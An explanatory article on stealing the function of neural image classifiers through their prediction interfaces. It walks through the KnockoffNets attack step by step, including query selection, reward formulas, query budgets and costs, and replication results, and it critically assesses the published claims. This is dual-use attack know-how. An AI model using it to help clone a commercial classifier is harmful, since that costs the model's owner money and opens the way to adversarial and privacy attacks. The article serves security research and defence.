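# Stealing the function of neural image classifiers: how the KnockoffNets, DFME and DFMS attacks work and what they cost in data and queries

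## What functionality stealing is and how its cost is measured

Functionality stealing is a way of copying a machine-learning model without obtaining the model itself. The attacker sends inputs to a model that somebody else runs, records the outputs, and trains a new model on the input-output pairs. The attack succeeds if the copy does the same job about as well, even though the two models can be completely different internally. Model stealing and model extraction are broader terms that also cover attempts to recover a model's exact parameters. The original model is called the victim and the copy is called the clone, though some papers call the copy a knockoff, student or substitute.

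Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, 47 of which attacked image classifiers.

### A classifier behind an interface

A company can sell access to a classifier without handing over the model. A customer's program sends an image to an interface on the company's servers and gets back a prediction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer machine learning this way, typically charging per query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) summarizes what an outsider sees as "image in, prediction out".

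A threat model states what an attacker knows and can do. In the threat model of Orekondy and colleagues, the attacker may send any image, and each query takes money or time. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), its parameters, or the images its owner used for training and testing. The attacker also does not know what the classes mean, and may see a probability of 0.42 for class 7 without knowing that class 7 is a species of bird. The threat model excludes attackers who can measure the power consumption or timing of the victim's hardware, which is a more intrusive kind of access.

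The most obvious harm to the owner of a copied model is financial. The owner has to collect and label training images, find a good architecture and pay for computing. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, cite a Google model that needed hardware costing 61,000 dollars for one training run, and add that the search for the right design often costs more than the final run. A customer who has a copy no longer needs to pay for queries. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, use Google's Cloud Vision service as their example of a paid classifier and warn that businesses using a copy could also compete unfairly with the owner.

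A clone also helps an attacker prepare further attacks, because the attacker can inspect all its parameters. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, mention adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make a classifier err), membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured how much a clone helps with model inversion. Their victim model recognised the faces of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying it directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Cloning it took 41,216, and the reconstruction then ran on the clone without further queries to the victim.

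### What an answer contains

How much each query leaks depends on how much of the victim's output the interface returns. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

| Form of the answer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
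|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft label (probabilities) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Hard label (most likely class) | cat | | |

The three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 gives the 0.665 for cat. The whole list of probabilities is called a soft label, while the hard label is just the word "cat". A blurred photograph with logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 has probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is close to a three-way tie. Its hard label is also "cat", so an attacker who receives only hard labels gets the same answer for both pictures.

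Soft labels also lose information, because probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. An attacker who wants to train a clone on logits therefore can't recover their exact values from the probabilities alone. An interface can also return only some of the probabilities, such as the top class with its score or the five most likely classes with theirs.

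Researchers disagree about what most real services return. Sanyal and colleagues write that it is only the top class, while Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, write that it is a probability for every class. Tramèr and colleagues examined five services in 2016 and found that four returned confidence scores. This count is stronger evidence than either claim, but it is a decade old.

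### From distillation to theft

Functionality stealing uses the same training method as knowledge distillation, a legitimate technique in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is usually used to compress a large model into a smaller one that needs less computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, attributed much of its power to the probabilities the teacher gives to the wrong classes. For a picture of a BMW, a classifier may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one still many times greater than the probability it gives "carrot". These ratios contain information about which classes resemble each other, and that information is lost in a hard label, which gives only the predicted class.

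They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student also had to match the large network's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. In a second experiment they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly after they raised a single parameter, its bias for that class. They chose the size of this increase using the test set, so the figure is a best case. Even so, a student can evidently learn much of a class from soft labels on pictures of other things, and an attacker whose pictures differ from the victim's training data depends on that.

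Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as a special case of functionality stealing in which whoever copies the model knows its task, training data and internals. An attacker knows none of these. Without the training images, the attacker has to decide what to send as queries. Not knowing the internals is a problem mainly for attackers who generate their own images. Training a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, normally requires gradients, which measure how the victim's output would change with each small change in the image. The victim's owner can compute gradients directly from the parameters, but an attacker has to estimate them from extra queries or find a substitute.

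### Accuracy, agreement and normalised accuracy

Three public collections of small colour images recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 38 papers used it, more than any other collection. CIFAR-100 comes from the same parent collection but has 100 classes, which makes the task harder. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits and is the easiest of the three.

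Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures of how good a clone is. Accuracy is the share of test images that the clone classifies correctly. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which the clone gives the same class as the victim, whether or not that class is correct. If the victim classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and the clone 88, the two may agree on anywhere from 83 to 93 images, depending on their errors.

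An attacker who wants a free classifier needs the copy to be accurate, not to repeat the victim's mistakes. An attacker preparing adversarial examples needs the copy to agree with the victim even when the victim is wrong, because an altered image is useful only if it fools the victim too. Agreement is harder to get. Jagielski and colleagues tried to find its limit on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by giving the attacker the victim's exact training set and training procedure. The copy still agreed with the victim on only about 93% of ordinary test images and 67% of adversarial examples. They disagreed because networks start from random parameters and see their training images in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce slightly different networks.

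On ordinary test images, a clone's accuracy and its agreement with the victim are usually close. One of the same team's clones on CIFAR-10 reached 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% agreement. A high accuracy figure therefore supports a claim about theft much better than a claim about follow-up attacks. It is easy to mix the two measures, as Truong and colleagues do when they define the goal of their attack as matching the victim's predictions and then report the clone's accuracy.

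Truong and colleagues report a clone's performance as normalised accuracy, its test accuracy divided by the victim's. Their CIFAR-10 victim classified 95.5% of test images correctly and their clone 88.1%, so the clone's normalised accuracy is 88.1 / 95.5 = 0.92, written 0.92×. The ratio makes it possible to compare attacks on victims of different quality, but it can make a clone look better than it is. The clone at 0.92× misclassifies 11.9% of images against the victim's 4.5%, more than two and a half times as many. The same ratio also means different things on different tasks. On SVHN, they reached 0.87× by querying the victim with random noise, so 0.90× there is a modest achievement.

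### What the attacker spends

Attacks differ in the images, the detail in the target model's answers, and the number of queries they need. Most of the dispute over how dangerous they are is about which of these a real attacker could get.

An attacker may have the victim's own training images, pictures of similar or unrelated things, or no images at all. With enough suitable images, an attacker could train a classifier without stealing, as Mei and colleagues argue, but only if the images have labels. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and 250 queries were enough to produce a clone with 88.0% accuracy, because the training method also used the images that were never sent to the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues found that "data-free" has two meanings. Some authors use it for attacks that involve no real images at any stage, while others allow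 real images for training the generator but not the clone.

More detailed answers from the target model can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the class names, some of their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

The query budget is the total number of inputs that the attacker sends to the victim, and it is the easiest measure to convert into money. In 2016 Google's minimum price for access to a customer's model was 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would cost 10,000 dollars. That is 400 queries for every image in the victim's training set. An attacker who owns the device that the victim runs on pays nothing per query. Published budgets can overstate or understate the number of queries an attack needs. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a budget is an upper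 limit, and that the clone may have stopped improving long before the attacker reached it. Truong and colleagues concede that their budget leaves out the trial runs in which they tuned the attack's settings, and that accuracy may be sensitive to those settings.

Comparing query counts alone can mislead, because an attacker can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing only attacks that assume the attacker has the same knowledge. They divided that knowledge into 24 combinations, none of which contained more than 11 papers.

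### Earlier attacks

Tramèr and colleagues worked on much simpler models, some of which an attacker can copy by solving equations. Logistic regression, a classifier with two classes, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the conversion and obtain one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries suffice. Across their datasets this took 41 queries on average and recovered the models almost exactly. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries for a near-perfect copy. They also extracted their own models from Amazon and BigML, with between 650 and 4,013 queries. The approach does not carry over to deep image classifiers. When Orekondy and colleagues tried it on theirs, the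 results were no better than guessing.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a deep network using only hard labels, and wanted the clone solely to make adversarial examples. Their method, known as JBDA (Jacobian-based dataset augmentation), starts from a handful of images. It repeatedly adds copies shifted in the directions to which the clone's output is most sensitive, and asks the victim to label them. The victim was a digit classifier that they had trained through the online service MetaMind, with an accuracy of 94.97%. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they used about 6,400 labelled images and got a clone with 67.00% accuracy. Starting from 150 MNIST images, they got 81.20%. Both clones were poor copies, but the victim still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the better one. The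 team had said from the outset that accuracy was not the aim, so JBDA's low accuracy in later comparisons of functionality stealing is unsurprising.

Three later attacks aim for accuracy on deep image classifiers. KnockoffNets, by Orekondy and colleagues, queries the victim with real images from other sources. DFME, by Truong and colleagues, uses no real images and instead trains a generator to produce queries on which the victim and clone give different outputs. DFMS, by Sanyal and colleagues, can steal from a victim that returns only class names. It uses unrelated photographs or drawn shapes to teach its generator what images look like.

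## KnockoffNets: querying with borrowed images

An attacker is unlikely to have labelled photographs of 200 bird species, but can easily download a million photographs of other things. In KnockoffNets, Orekondy and colleagues sent such borrowed (surrogate) images to a victim classifier and trained a clone on its outputs. Most of the images had nothing to do with the victim's task.

### The attack step by step

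1. The attacker chooses a large pool of images. In the main experiments this was ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.
2. The attacker draws images from the pool and sends them to the victim until the query budget runs out.
3. The attacker stores each image together with the victim's answer. The stored pairs are called the transfer set.
4. The attacker picks a network architecture and trains it to give the same answers as the victim on the stored images.

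In the simplest version, the attacker draws images at random and no longer needs the victim after step 3. Orekondy and colleagues trained each clone on the stored pairs 100 times over, so 60,000 queries provided six million training examples, counting repeats.

The borrowed images have no correct label among the victim's classes. A bird classifier shown a teapot still spreads its probability over all 200 species, and the clone learns to reproduce those probabilities. Ordinary distillation usually adds a second loss based on the true labels, but the attacker has none and trains the clone on the victim's probabilities alone.

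### The loss on a single answer

Training needs a number that measures how far the clone's answer is from the victim's. KnockoffNets uses cross-entropy. If the victim gives class k the probability p(k) and the clone gives it q(k), then

loss = − Σ p(k) · log q(k)

with the sum running over all classes. In ordinary training p is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so only one term survives. Here every class contributes, weighted by the probability the victim gave it.

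For the picture in the earlier table, the victim outputs cat 0.665, dog 0.245 and truck 0.090, while the half-trained clone might output 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Class | Victim | Clone | Term with the soft label | Term with the hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.665 | 0.50 | 0.461 | 0.693 |
| Dog | 0.245 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.090 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Loss | | | 0.901 | 0.693 |

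The two losses have different minimums, so the smaller number doesn't mean a better clone. With the soft label, the minimum is 0.833, which the loss reaches when the clone's probabilities equal the victim's. The remaining gap of 0.068 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Minimising the loss is the same as minimising this gap. With the hard label, the minimum is zero, and the clone reaches it only by giving "cat" a probability of 1. Hard labels therefore push the clone towards giving one class a probability of 1, even on pictures where the victim spread its probability over several classes.

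Hard labels also can't correct the clone's ranking of the other classes. If the clone had assigned 0.20 to dog and 0.30 to truck, the soft-label loss would rise to 0.964 because the victim gives dog a much higher probability than truck, while the hard-label loss would stay at 0.693.

### Choosing images at random or by reward

Random choice gives every image in the pool the same chance of being sent and never sends one twice. It can waste queries, for example by sending hundreds of dog photographs to a bird classifier.

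The alternative, which Orekondy and colleagues call adaptive, uses the victim's answers to learn which kinds of image are worth sending. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find the best-paying machine while playing. Here, each machine corresponds to a label attached to images in the pool, such as "goldfinch" or "teapot". The attacker therefore needs a labelled pool, although the labels don't have to match the victim's classes.

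The labels are the leaves of a tree, which for ImageNet has three levels: a root, 30 broad groups and the 1,000 labels. Orekondy and colleagues formed the groups by clustering labels whose images had similar features in a pretrained network. To pick images, the algorithm starts at the root and samples one branch at each level until it reaches a label, then takes a few images with that label.

Each branch z has a score H(z), and a softmax over the scores of neighbouring branches gives the probability π(z) of drawing it. At the start, the scores make every label equally likely. After each draw the algorithm receives a reward r and compares it with the average reward r̄ over the last 25 steps. It then updates the scores:

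drawn branch: H(z) ← H(z) + α · (r − r̄) · (1 − π(z))

each neighbouring branch: H(z′) ← H(z′) − α · (r − r̄) · π(z′)

The step size α is 1 divided by the number of times the algorithm has drawn the branch, so early rewards move the scores more than later ones.

Suppose there are three branches, animals, plants and artefacts, each with a score of 0 and a probability of one third. The algorithm draws animals for the first time and gets a reward of 0.8 when the recent average is 0.5. The score for animals rises by 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, and the other two scores fall by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The softmax then gives animals a probability of 40.3% and each of the others 29.9%. A reward below average would have lowered the score for animals and raised the other two.

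The published paper has a plus sign in the second line where the standard bandit rule has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with only two branches, a plus would raise both scores by the same amount after a good reward, and the probabilities would never change.

Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards:

- **Certainty** is the victim's highest probability minus its second highest. The answer in the table scores 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42, and the blurred photograph from the earlier example scores only 0.04. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's task can take high certainty as a hint that a picture resembles the victim's training images.
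- **Diversity** compares the latest answer with the average of recent answers and adds up the increases, ignoring classes whose probability fell. If recent answers averaged 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the answer in the table scores just 0.065. An answer of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 scores 0.80. This reward stops the algorithm from sending endless pictures of one class.
- **Loss** is the cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the clone's, 0.901 in the table. It favours pictures that the clone still gets wrong.

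When the algorithm uses more than one reward, it rescales each to between 0 and 1 and adds them. Computing the loss reward requires a clone, so the attacker trains a provisional one during querying, four images at a time. After querying, the attacker trains again on the complete transfer set, and all the published accuracies come from this second training.

Researchers still use the adaptive version. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it, with the loss reward, as one of two test attacks. That experiment splits each dataset into parts for the victim, the attacker and testing, so the attacker's images come from the same source as the victim's. This makes the attack easier than it was in the original experiments.

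### Four victims and 60,000 queries

The original experiments used four victims:

- Caltech256 recognises 256 kinds of everyday object.
- CUBS200 recognises 200 bird species from only about 30 training pictures each.
- Indoor67 recognises 67 kinds of room or other indoor scene.
- Diabetic5 grades photographs of the retina on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease.

All four victims and their clones were ResNet-34 networks, a common design with 34 layers. Besides using ImageNet, Orekondy and colleagues built a second pool of about 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For comparison, they also trained a clone on each victim's own training images, with the victim's outputs as labels.

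The next table gives the accuracies. Those for the two borrowed pools are for random choice with 60,000 queries.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Clone from the victim's own images | Clone from ImageNet | Clone from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05×) | 75.4% (0.96×) | 73.6% (0.93×) |
| CUBS200 | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92×) | 68.0% (0.89×) | 65.6% (0.86×) |
| Indoor67 | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99×) | 66.5% (0.89×) | 69.9% (0.93×) |
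| Diabetic5 | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93×) | 47.7% (0.82×) | 47.0% (0.81×) |

In the most striking result, a clone of the bird classifier trained with 60,000 pictures of mostly unrelated things came within 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained with the victim's own bird photographs. This is partly because the victim had only 6,000 training images, so the attacker with borrowed pictures had ten times as many answers to train on.

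The retina result is weaker than the ratio of clone to victim accuracy suggests, because the test set has equal numbers of images from all five grades and guessing gets 20%. The victim scores 38.1 points above guessing and the ImageNet clone scores 27.7 points above it, which is 73% of the victim's margin.

Results from the two pools differed by at most 0.04×, and Orekondy and colleagues conclude from this that any large and diverse set of images will work. Two pools of general photographs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and later runs with poorly matched images did much worse.

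### Classes that the attacker never queried

Many of the victims' classes had no counterpart in the pools. Counting by name, ImageNet covers 108 of the 256 Caltech256 classes, 10 of the 67 indoor scenes, 2 of the 200 bird species and none of the retina grades. The clones still recognised pictures from the missing classes. For example, the cartoon character Homer Simpson is a class in Caltech256 but not in ImageNet, and Orekondy and colleagues report that the clone classified 92% of his test pictures correctly. In the supplement, they split the classes of Caltech256 and Indoor67 into those with and without a counterpart in the pool. The clones did better on classes with a counterpart, but scored above 70% on the others for both victims.

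This fits the earlier experiment by Hinton and colleagues, in which a student model that had never seen a 3 could still recognise most 3s. The victim gives some borrowed pictures a high "Homer Simpson" score because they share colours or shapes with the cartoon, and the clone learns these associations. Its mistakes can be sensible too. For one picture of Homer Simpson, it gave Superman a score of 0.42 and Homer 0.40.

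Counting matches by name, though, makes the gap between pool and task look wider than it is. ImageNet has a general "hummingbird" category, which Orekondy and colleagues did not count as a match for any of the three hummingbird species in CUBS200. It also has goldfinches, juncos and plenty of other birds. The clone of the bird classifier therefore trained on bird images, even though it never saw most of the 200 species. Only the Diabetic5 victim had nothing close to its task in the pool, and its clones have the lowest ratios in the table.

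### What adaptive choice added

The benefit of adaptive choice depends mainly on whether the pool contains the victim's own training images. To test this, Orekondy and colleagues built a pool of 2.2 million images from ImageNet, OpenImages and all four victims' training sets, which they call the closed-world case. The table shows the clone's accuracy after 60,000 queries, with random choice first and adaptive choice second.

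| Victim | Combined pool | ImageNet only | OpenImages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 76.6% → 82.7% | 75.4% → 76.2% | 73.6% → 74.2% |
| CUBS200 | 68.3% → 74.7% | 68.0% → 69.7% | 65.6% → 70.1% |
| Indoor67 | 68.3% → 76.3% | 66.5% → 69.9% | 69.9% → 70.2% |
| Diabetic5 | 48.9% → 48.3% | 47.7% → 44.6% | 47.0% → 47.7% |

In the combined pool, adaptive choice raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points for three victims, and two of the clones became more accurate than the classifiers they copied. For the bird classifier, CUBS200, it reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries, while random choice needed 60,000. Random choice gains little from having the victim's training images in the pool because it seldom picks them. Of 60,000 random draws, fewer than 200 would be among the bird classifier's 6,000 training images. The adaptive algorithm found these images early. It started with labels from the bird collection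 and moved on to related pictures, such as ostriches, once it had used up the matching images.

An attacker is unlikely to have the victim's training images mixed into a labelled pool. The supplement includes a milder test, in which the pool held only a tenth of the victim's images. Adaptive choice then lost at most 3 points on Caltech256. Even that pool contained real training images sorted under the victim's own class names.

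Without the victim's images, the gains were small. Six of the eight results in the last two columns improved by less than 2 points or got worse. The largest gain was 4.5 points, on CUBS200 with OpenImages, where the adaptive clone also reached 57% accuracy with 1.5 times fewer queries. Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across victims, but in their results the Diabetic5 clone lost 3.1 points with the ImageNet pool. They say this victim is difficult because it answers confidently whatever the picture, so the certainty reward can't distinguish useful images from useless ones.

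The rewards also performed differently in the two cases. In the combined pool, rewarding certainty alone worked best, since the task was to find the victim's images and keep drawing them. Rewarding uncertainty did worse. Active learning, a method for choosing which examples a person should label, often prefers uncertain examples because the person's answer will settle the doubt. Here the victim supplies the labels, and the images it is uncertain about are mostly unrelated to its task. With ImageNet alone, combining all the rewards helped a little on CUBS200 and hardly at all elsewhere. In their summary of the work, Orekondy and colleagues call random choice a "highly competitive baseline", which is a fair reading of the results for an attacker without the victim's images.

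### When the victim returns less

The figures so far assume that the victim returns a probability for every class. Orekondy and colleagues also tried shorter answers, using Caltech256 as the victim, ImageNet as the pool and budgets of up to 40,000 queries. They give the results as a share of the accuracy that the clone reached with full answers:

| What the victim returns | Share of the full-answer accuracy |
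|---|---|
| Probabilities rounded to two decimals | 0.99× |
| The five highest probabilities | 0.96× |
| The two highest probabilities | 0.91× |
| The class name only | 0.76× to 0.84× |

Rounding the victim's probabilities or returning only the top five barely affects the attack, but returning only class names reduces the clone's accuracy by between a sixth and a quarter. KnockoffNets concludes more broadly that less informative answers barely affect the attack, based on tests of only one victim.

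Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack independently and tested class names on five victims. They used 100,000 random ImageNet pictures. The loss depended heavily on how many classes the victim had:

| Victim | Classes | Clone with full answers | Clone with class names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% (0.92×) | 41.9% (0.56×) |
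| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% (0.71×) | 18.0% (0.23×) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 92.4% (0.94×) | 91.6% (0.93×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% (0.75×) | 53.6% (0.57×) |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% (0.83×) | 54.7% (0.77×) |

The exact numbers are not very reliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the CUBS200 clone with full answers reaches 70.9% instead of 54.8%, and the CIFAR-10 clone 88.2% instead of 71.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In slides for a December 2019 talk, Atli and colleagues reported smaller losses when the clone is trained on class names alone, with accuracies of 57.2% on Caltech256, 42.5% on CUBS200 and 84.4% on CIFAR-10. In both sets of figures, the bird classifier loses the most accuracy, and the traffic sign and retina classifiers lose little or none. That makes sense, since class names alone hide the resemblances between classes, and a classifier of 200 similar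 species has the most of them.

Hiding a classifier's probabilities makes KnockoffNets considerably less effective when the classifier has hundreds of classes, but does little when it has a few dozen distinct classes or fewer.

### Other architectures

An attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, so it matters whether the clone has to share it. Orekondy and colleagues attacked two Caltech256 victims, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, which is an older and quite different design. They tried seven clone architectures, from AlexNet, a small network from 2012, to the much deeper ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161.

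Larger clones did better. AlexNet did worst and the two deepest networks did best against both victims. A ResNet-34 copied a VGG-16 about as well as a VGG-16 copied a ResNet-34. An attacker isn't trying to compress the victim, so they can pick a large network.

Atli and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss of accuracy when the clone's architecture differed from the victim's. When they copied ResNet-34 victims with VGG-16 clones, normalised accuracy fell moderately, from 0.97× to 0.92× on traffic signs and from 0.93× to 0.87× on CIFAR-10, and the clones remained useful.

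### A commercial face service

In their last experiment, Orekondy and colleagues attacked an unnamed paid online service. It takes a photograph and returns characteristics of each face in it with a confidence score. Such services charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries at the time.

The service returns nothing for a picture without a face, so querying it with ImageNet photographs would have wasted money. KnockoffNets instead used two pools of faces, 220,000 celebrity pictures from CelebA and 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages. The attacker also knew what the service's outputs meant, unlike the attacker in the paper's main experiments. KnockoffNets chose the images at random because the faces lacked suitable labels for the adaptive method.

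Orekondy and colleagues had no access to the service's test set, so they made their own. For each of the two face collections, they sent about 5,000 images to the service, took its answers as provisional labels and checked them by hand. The clones' accuracy on these images was 0.76× to 0.82× the service's. Clones trained on the OpenImages faces did best, with 0.82× on both test sets, which they attributed to the greater variety of the images. A ResNet-101 clone did no better than a ResNet-34 clone.

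The test labels favour the clone somewhat because they began as the service's own answers, and a human checker tends to let a plausible answer stand, for example when a face could be either of two ages. On such images the score measures agreement with the service more than accuracy. The test images also came from the same two collections as the queries, so a clone trained and tested on CelebA was scored on images similar to those it had learned from.

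They estimate the cost at 30 dollars, which matches 30,000 queries, the largest budget they show, at the lower of the two prices. This covers only the queries, not the computing, the collection of the faces or the hours of checking. The experiment is still valuable because the victim was someone else's product, whose training set and architecture the researchers did not know.

### What the attacker needs

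An attacker who chooses images at random needs a large and varied collection, which can be unlabelled. Adaptive choice needs the same kind of collection, but with labels. Both need a service that accepts tens of thousands of queries and preferably returns probabilities. The computing is modest, as training one clone takes about three days according to the slides by Atli and colleagues.

In the main experiments, each clone started from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, so the 60,000 queries are only part of the data that went into it. Before the first query, the clone could already detect fur, feathers, wheels and thousands of other features, and the attack only had to teach it how the victim turns such features into classes. Networks trained on ImageNet are free to download, and most people who train image classifiers on small datasets start from one.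 All four victims had also started from ImageNet weights.

In the supplement, Orekondy and colleagues tested cloning without this shared start. They trained three new victims from random parameters and cloned them, sometimes from random parameters and sometimes from a network pretrained on another task. A classifier of handwritten digits was easy to copy either way. A clone that started from random parameters reached 0.98× the victim's accuracy with any of four image pools, including pictures of clothing and Japanese characters. CIFAR-10 was much harder. After 50,000 queries, the clone reached 46.5% accuracy from random parameters and 78.9% with pretraining. The text is unclear about which images they used as queries for this comparison, but the gap is so large that pretraining almost certainly matters on anything harder than digits.

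Atli and colleagues attacked both victims built on pretrained weights and victims trained from scratch. Their clones of pretrained ResNet-34 victims reached 0.97× the victim's accuracy on traffic signs and 0.93× on CIFAR-10. The victims trained from scratch were two small networks of five and nine layers, built for the same two tasks. Clones of these still started from ImageNet weights, but they reached only 0.59× to 0.61× on traffic signs and 0.73× to 0.76× on CIFAR-10. The small victims differed from the large ones in size and architecture as well as in their starting weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each.

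Their replication otherwise supports the original results where the conditions match. With pretrained ResNet-34 networks for both victim and clone, they got 0.97× on Caltech256 and 0.91× on CUBS200, against 0.96× and 0.89× in the original. Diabetic5 came out lower, at 0.75× against 0.82×. Their retina classifier was more accurate than the original one (71.1% against 58.1%), but the clone's accuracy rose by less than half as much. The two teams prepared the retina images differently and used different test sets, but the attack copied this victim worst in both studies.

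## How closely the borrowed images must match

Orekondy and colleagues concluded from two pools of general photographs that any large and diverse collection would work. Other groups later tried the same attack, or close variants of it, with street numbers, retina scans, small sets of unrelated pictures and pure noise. Their clones ranged from nearly as good as the victim to no better than guessing, depending on the pool.

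### Street numbers, handwriting and noise

Truong and colleagues compared the widest range of surrogate image pools, to justify an attack that needs no images. They trained one victim on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, then cloned each with several pools, using at most 50,000 distinct images from any pool. MNIST digits are grey and slightly smaller than the victims' images, so they enlarged the digits and copied the grey values into all three colour channels.

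Truong and colleagues trained the clones on softened probabilities, which come from dividing every logit by a temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 5, the cat picture's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the clone learns more from the unlikely classes. An attacker who sees only probabilities can soften them too, because their logarithms differ from the logits only by a constant, which cancels out in the softmax. Truong and colleagues tried four temperatures and two training schedules and reported the best result for each pool, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the low scores.

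| Surrogate images | Clone of the CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | Clone of the SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | – |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits only | – | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

An attacker can copy the digit classifier with almost any inputs, including noise, but the CIFAR-10 clone gets worse as the borrowed images become less like the victim's own. Truong and colleagues suggest that telling digits apart is a simpler task, which a network can learn even from meaningless inputs.

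Similarity between the two sets of images can't fully explain the results, because it is the same in both directions. Querying the digit classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles produced an almost perfect copy (96.0%), but querying the animal and vehicle classifier with pictures of house numbers produced a poor one (66.6%). CIFAR-10 pictures vary much more than pictures of house numbers, and they probably produce a wider range of outputs from any victim model.

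Missing classes did little harm in the one case tested. A clone trained on images from only five of the ten digit classes still reached 96.1% accuracy on all ten. This is easier with SVHN because many of its pictures also show parts of neighbouring digits.

These results show that not every large set works. They are weaker evidence about sets that are both large and diverse, because SVHN and MNIST contain only digits. CIFAR-100 was the only varied pool tested on the harder victim, and it comes from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, so its success could be due to either its variety or its similarity to CIFAR-10.

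### The blending test

To measure the effect of similarity more gradually, Truong and colleagues mixed the victim's own images with surrogate images, pixel by pixel:

x = (1 − λ) · target + λ · surrogate

The target is a picture from CIFAR-10, the surrogate is one from SVHN or MNIST, and λ runs from 0 to 1. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the target and 100 in the surrogate, λ = 0.25 gives 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175. The result looks like a double exposure in which, as λ rises, a frog fades and a house number gets stronger.

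The clone's accuracy fell as λ rose with both surrogate sets. Truong and colleagues concluded from this and the earlier results that the attack's success depends largely on how complex the victim's task is, and that similarity to the victim's data "appears to be critical" for complex tasks.

The first conclusion has good support. The second is harder to apply to a real attacker, because λ measures how much of the victim's own data is left in each picture, and no attacker has half-faded training images. A low score at high λ could also mean that the pictures had become too uniform, since both surrogate sets contained only digits.

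They add that finding a good surrogate set may cost an attacker nearly as much as training a classifier from scratch. But they did not measure any costs, and CIFAR-100 is free to download. The argument is stronger for rare images such as medical scans, which are hard to get even without labels.

### A large pool of retina scans

Atli and colleagues, whose replication came close to the original results on everyday objects and birds, also ran KnockoffNets with a deliberately bad pool of images. They sent retina photographs to their other four victims, which recognise objects, birds, traffic signs and the CIFAR-10 classes. The clones reached 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy, compared with 70.9% to 94.8% for clones of the same victims made with ImageNet pictures. The retina collection has more than 85,000 training images, but a classifier of birds or trucks barely distinguishes between them.

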